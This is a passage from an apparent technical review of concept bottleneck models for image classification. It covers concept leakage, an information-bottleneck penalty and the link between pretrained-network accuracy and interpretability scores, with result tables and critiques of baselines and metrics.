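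A reader may therefore have to choose between a label layer that is easy to follow but uses unnamed information, and one that uses only named concepts in a way nobody can follow. A better design can sometimes avoid this choice. One rule-based model achieved nearly perfect accuracy and independence on the digits when it was given rules from a decision tree.

#### What the score can miss

The SIS doesn't test whether the concepts mean what their names suggest. If a bird model infers "black wings" from the whole bird, it can score 100% while its explanations are wrong. To reduce this leakage, Debot and Marra turn each concept score into a yes or no and prevent the label loss from changing the concept layer.

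The score can also be too high when one class is rare. Suppose 5% of cases are positive, and a model finds all of them through its side channel. In bottleneck mode, it predicts "negative" for every case. The two modes agree on 95% of cases, even though every positive prediction depended on unnamed information.

Some evidence suggests that the penalty does more than improve the score it is designed to improve. When the researchers corrected the models' concepts, the penalised models responded better. This makes sense, because a model that relies less on its side channel has to rely more on its concepts.

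### Removing surplus information from concepts

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, try to prevent leakage in the concept scores themselves. They use mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Training aims to maximise

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β × I(X; C)

Here X is the image, Z the network's internal features, C the concept scores and Y the label. The first two terms reward concept scores that reflect the features and predict the label. The last penalises scores that contain a lot of information about the image. The method implements this by adding random noise to each concept score and learning how much to add. The noise can hide small differences between scores that might otherwise reveal the species.

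The researchers added two versions of this penalty to several kinds of concept model. The table shows accuracy on photographs of birds (CUB), animals (AwA2) and a wider range of objects (aPY), with the better version of the penalty in each case.

| Dataset | Black box | Joint CBM | Joint CBM with penalty | Best concept model | Best concept model with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 91.9% | 70.8% | 72.7% | 76.1% | 77.8% |
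| AwA2 | 89.3% | 87.6% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| aPY | 86.6% | 79.7% | 86.0% | 87.3% | 87.9% |

The penalty helped every concept model on CUB, but even the best one remained 14.1 points behind the black box. On AwA2 the changes were small, and some models got worse. On aPY the best model with the penalty beat the black box, but so did the best model without it.

Leakage fell at the same time. On CUB, the joint CBM's score for impurities within single concepts dropped from 4.69 to 2.00, and its score for impurities spread over the whole set from 66.3 to 62.3. The researchers also corrected groups of concepts, as a user might. The penalised models became more accurate with each correction, while the plain joint CBM's accuracy dipped partway through. This is useful evidence because the penalty doesn't train for corrections directly.

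#### How much of the gain is real?

Much of the improvement on CUB could come from a weak baseline. The joint CBM in the table had trained for 100 passes through the data. Training it for 1,000 passes without any penalty raised its accuracy by 8.7 points, to 79.5%, while the penalty had added only 1.9 points.

The penalised models also improved with longer training, to 80.6% and 81.0%. They kept a lead of one or two points, which together with their lower leakage is the best candidate here for a real gain in both accuracy and interpretability. But the main leakage tests appear to use the shorter training. Concept accuracy barely changed during the extra 900 passes, while label accuracy rose by nearly nine points. Galliamov and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible reason, but growing leakage could produce the same pattern.

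It is also unclear why the penalty works. It should make the concept scores carry less information about the image, yet the plain CBMs compressed the image more than the penalised ones. The researchers attribute this to the plain models discarding useful information along with the rest. The strength of the penalty hardly affected accuracy, which stayed between 72.2% and 72.9% on CUB as β rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

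The random noise may explain some of the gain, since noise during training often reduces overfitting. Training a model with the noise and with β set to zero would test this, but none of the six β values compared is zero.

The concept labels on CUB are a further problem. All the models in the comparison had a concept accuracy of about 95% or 96%. Saralajew and colleagues found in their audit that a model can reach that level only by using the species to infer concepts that aren't visible in the photograph. Lower leakage scores therefore don't prove that a prediction of "black wings" describes the wings in the photograph.

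### Accuracy and interpretability in pretrained networks

*Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) makes the most optimistic claim, that in pretrained image networks, improving either accuracy or interpretability improves the other.

They measure interpretability by how much accuracy survives when a classifier has to use concepts. They take a network's internal features, convert them into scores for a list of concepts, and set the weakest scores to zero. A linear classifier then predicts the label from the scores that remain:

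retention = accuracy from concept scores / accuracy from the original features

Suppose a network's original features give 80% accuracy, and the concept scores give 78% with all the concepts, 72% with half of them and 40% with very few. Retention is the concept-score accuracy divided by the original accuracy, so it is 0.975, 0.90 and 0.50. The Inherent Interpretability Score is the average retention as the share of discarded concepts goes from none to all.

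Across 14 pretrained networks, the more accurate ones tended to have higher scores. The pattern held on four datasets and with four ways of building the list of concepts. These are some of the results on ImageNet:

| Network | Accuracy from original features | Accuracy from concepts | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 80.58% | 78.50% | 97.42% |
| Swin-T | 81.46% | 78.72% | 96.63% |
| Swin-B | 83.61% | 81.88% | 97.93% |
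| ViT-L | 87.99% | 86.85% | 98.70% |

ViT-L lost only 1.14 points of accuracy, compared with 2.08 for ViT-B, so the pattern isn't just an effect of dividing by a larger number. If ViT-L had also lost 2.08 points, its retention would have been 97.6%. A developer who has to use concepts therefore has a good reason to start with a strong network. Predicting from concepts still lowered the accuracy of every network in the table, by 1.1 to 2.7 points.

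#### What the score measures

Concepts score well if they preserve accuracy, whether or not they mean anything. The ImageNet list has 4,751 text concepts, and experiments with random words have shown that a long enough list of meaningless concepts can preserve almost all of a network's accuracy. The lists made from image patches have only 200 concepts, which makes accuracy harder to preserve. Discarding weak concepts makes it harder still, but this tests how few concepts the classifier needs, not whether their names are right.

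Early in training, the score is high because the original features and the concepts are about equally inaccurate. A network that has learned nothing can therefore look highly interpretable. Shen and colleagues consider this harmless because they use the score on trained networks, but it shows that the score can rise without anyone understanding the network better.

#### Whether improving one improves the other

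A correlation between interpretability and accuracy across networks doesn't establish that either improves the other. Larger networks and better pretraining could raise both. Stronger features make many things easier to predict, including a bird's species and a concept score that correlates with it.

The researchers therefore also ran a direct test. They fine-tuned four networks with a second classifier attached, which had to predict the label from a reduced set of internal dimensions. Accuracy rose in all four:

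| Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.66% | 77.36% |
| ViT-B | 80.58% | 81.07% |
| Swin-T | 81.46% | 81.80% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.42% | 82.63% |

But to save time, the researchers replaced the list of named concepts in the second classifier with a matrix that the network learned, so training rewarded compact features whether or not a person could name them. They report, though, that this also raised the original score, which uses concepts.

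Most of the gain in accuracy also seems to come from something other than discarding dimensions. A further comparison, apparently on the same ResNet-50, varied the share of dimensions withheld from the second classifier. Accuracy was 76.62% with none withheld, 77.07% with a tenth withheld and 76.67% with nine tenths withheld. About two thirds of the best improvement over 75.66% was therefore present when no dimensions were discarded. Extra training or the second classifier itself could account for that part.

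ResNet-50 gained the most accuracy, but it also had the most room to improve. Torchvision's second set of weights for the same network, which was trained better, reaches 80.9% without any interpretability term. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 was still less accurate than that.
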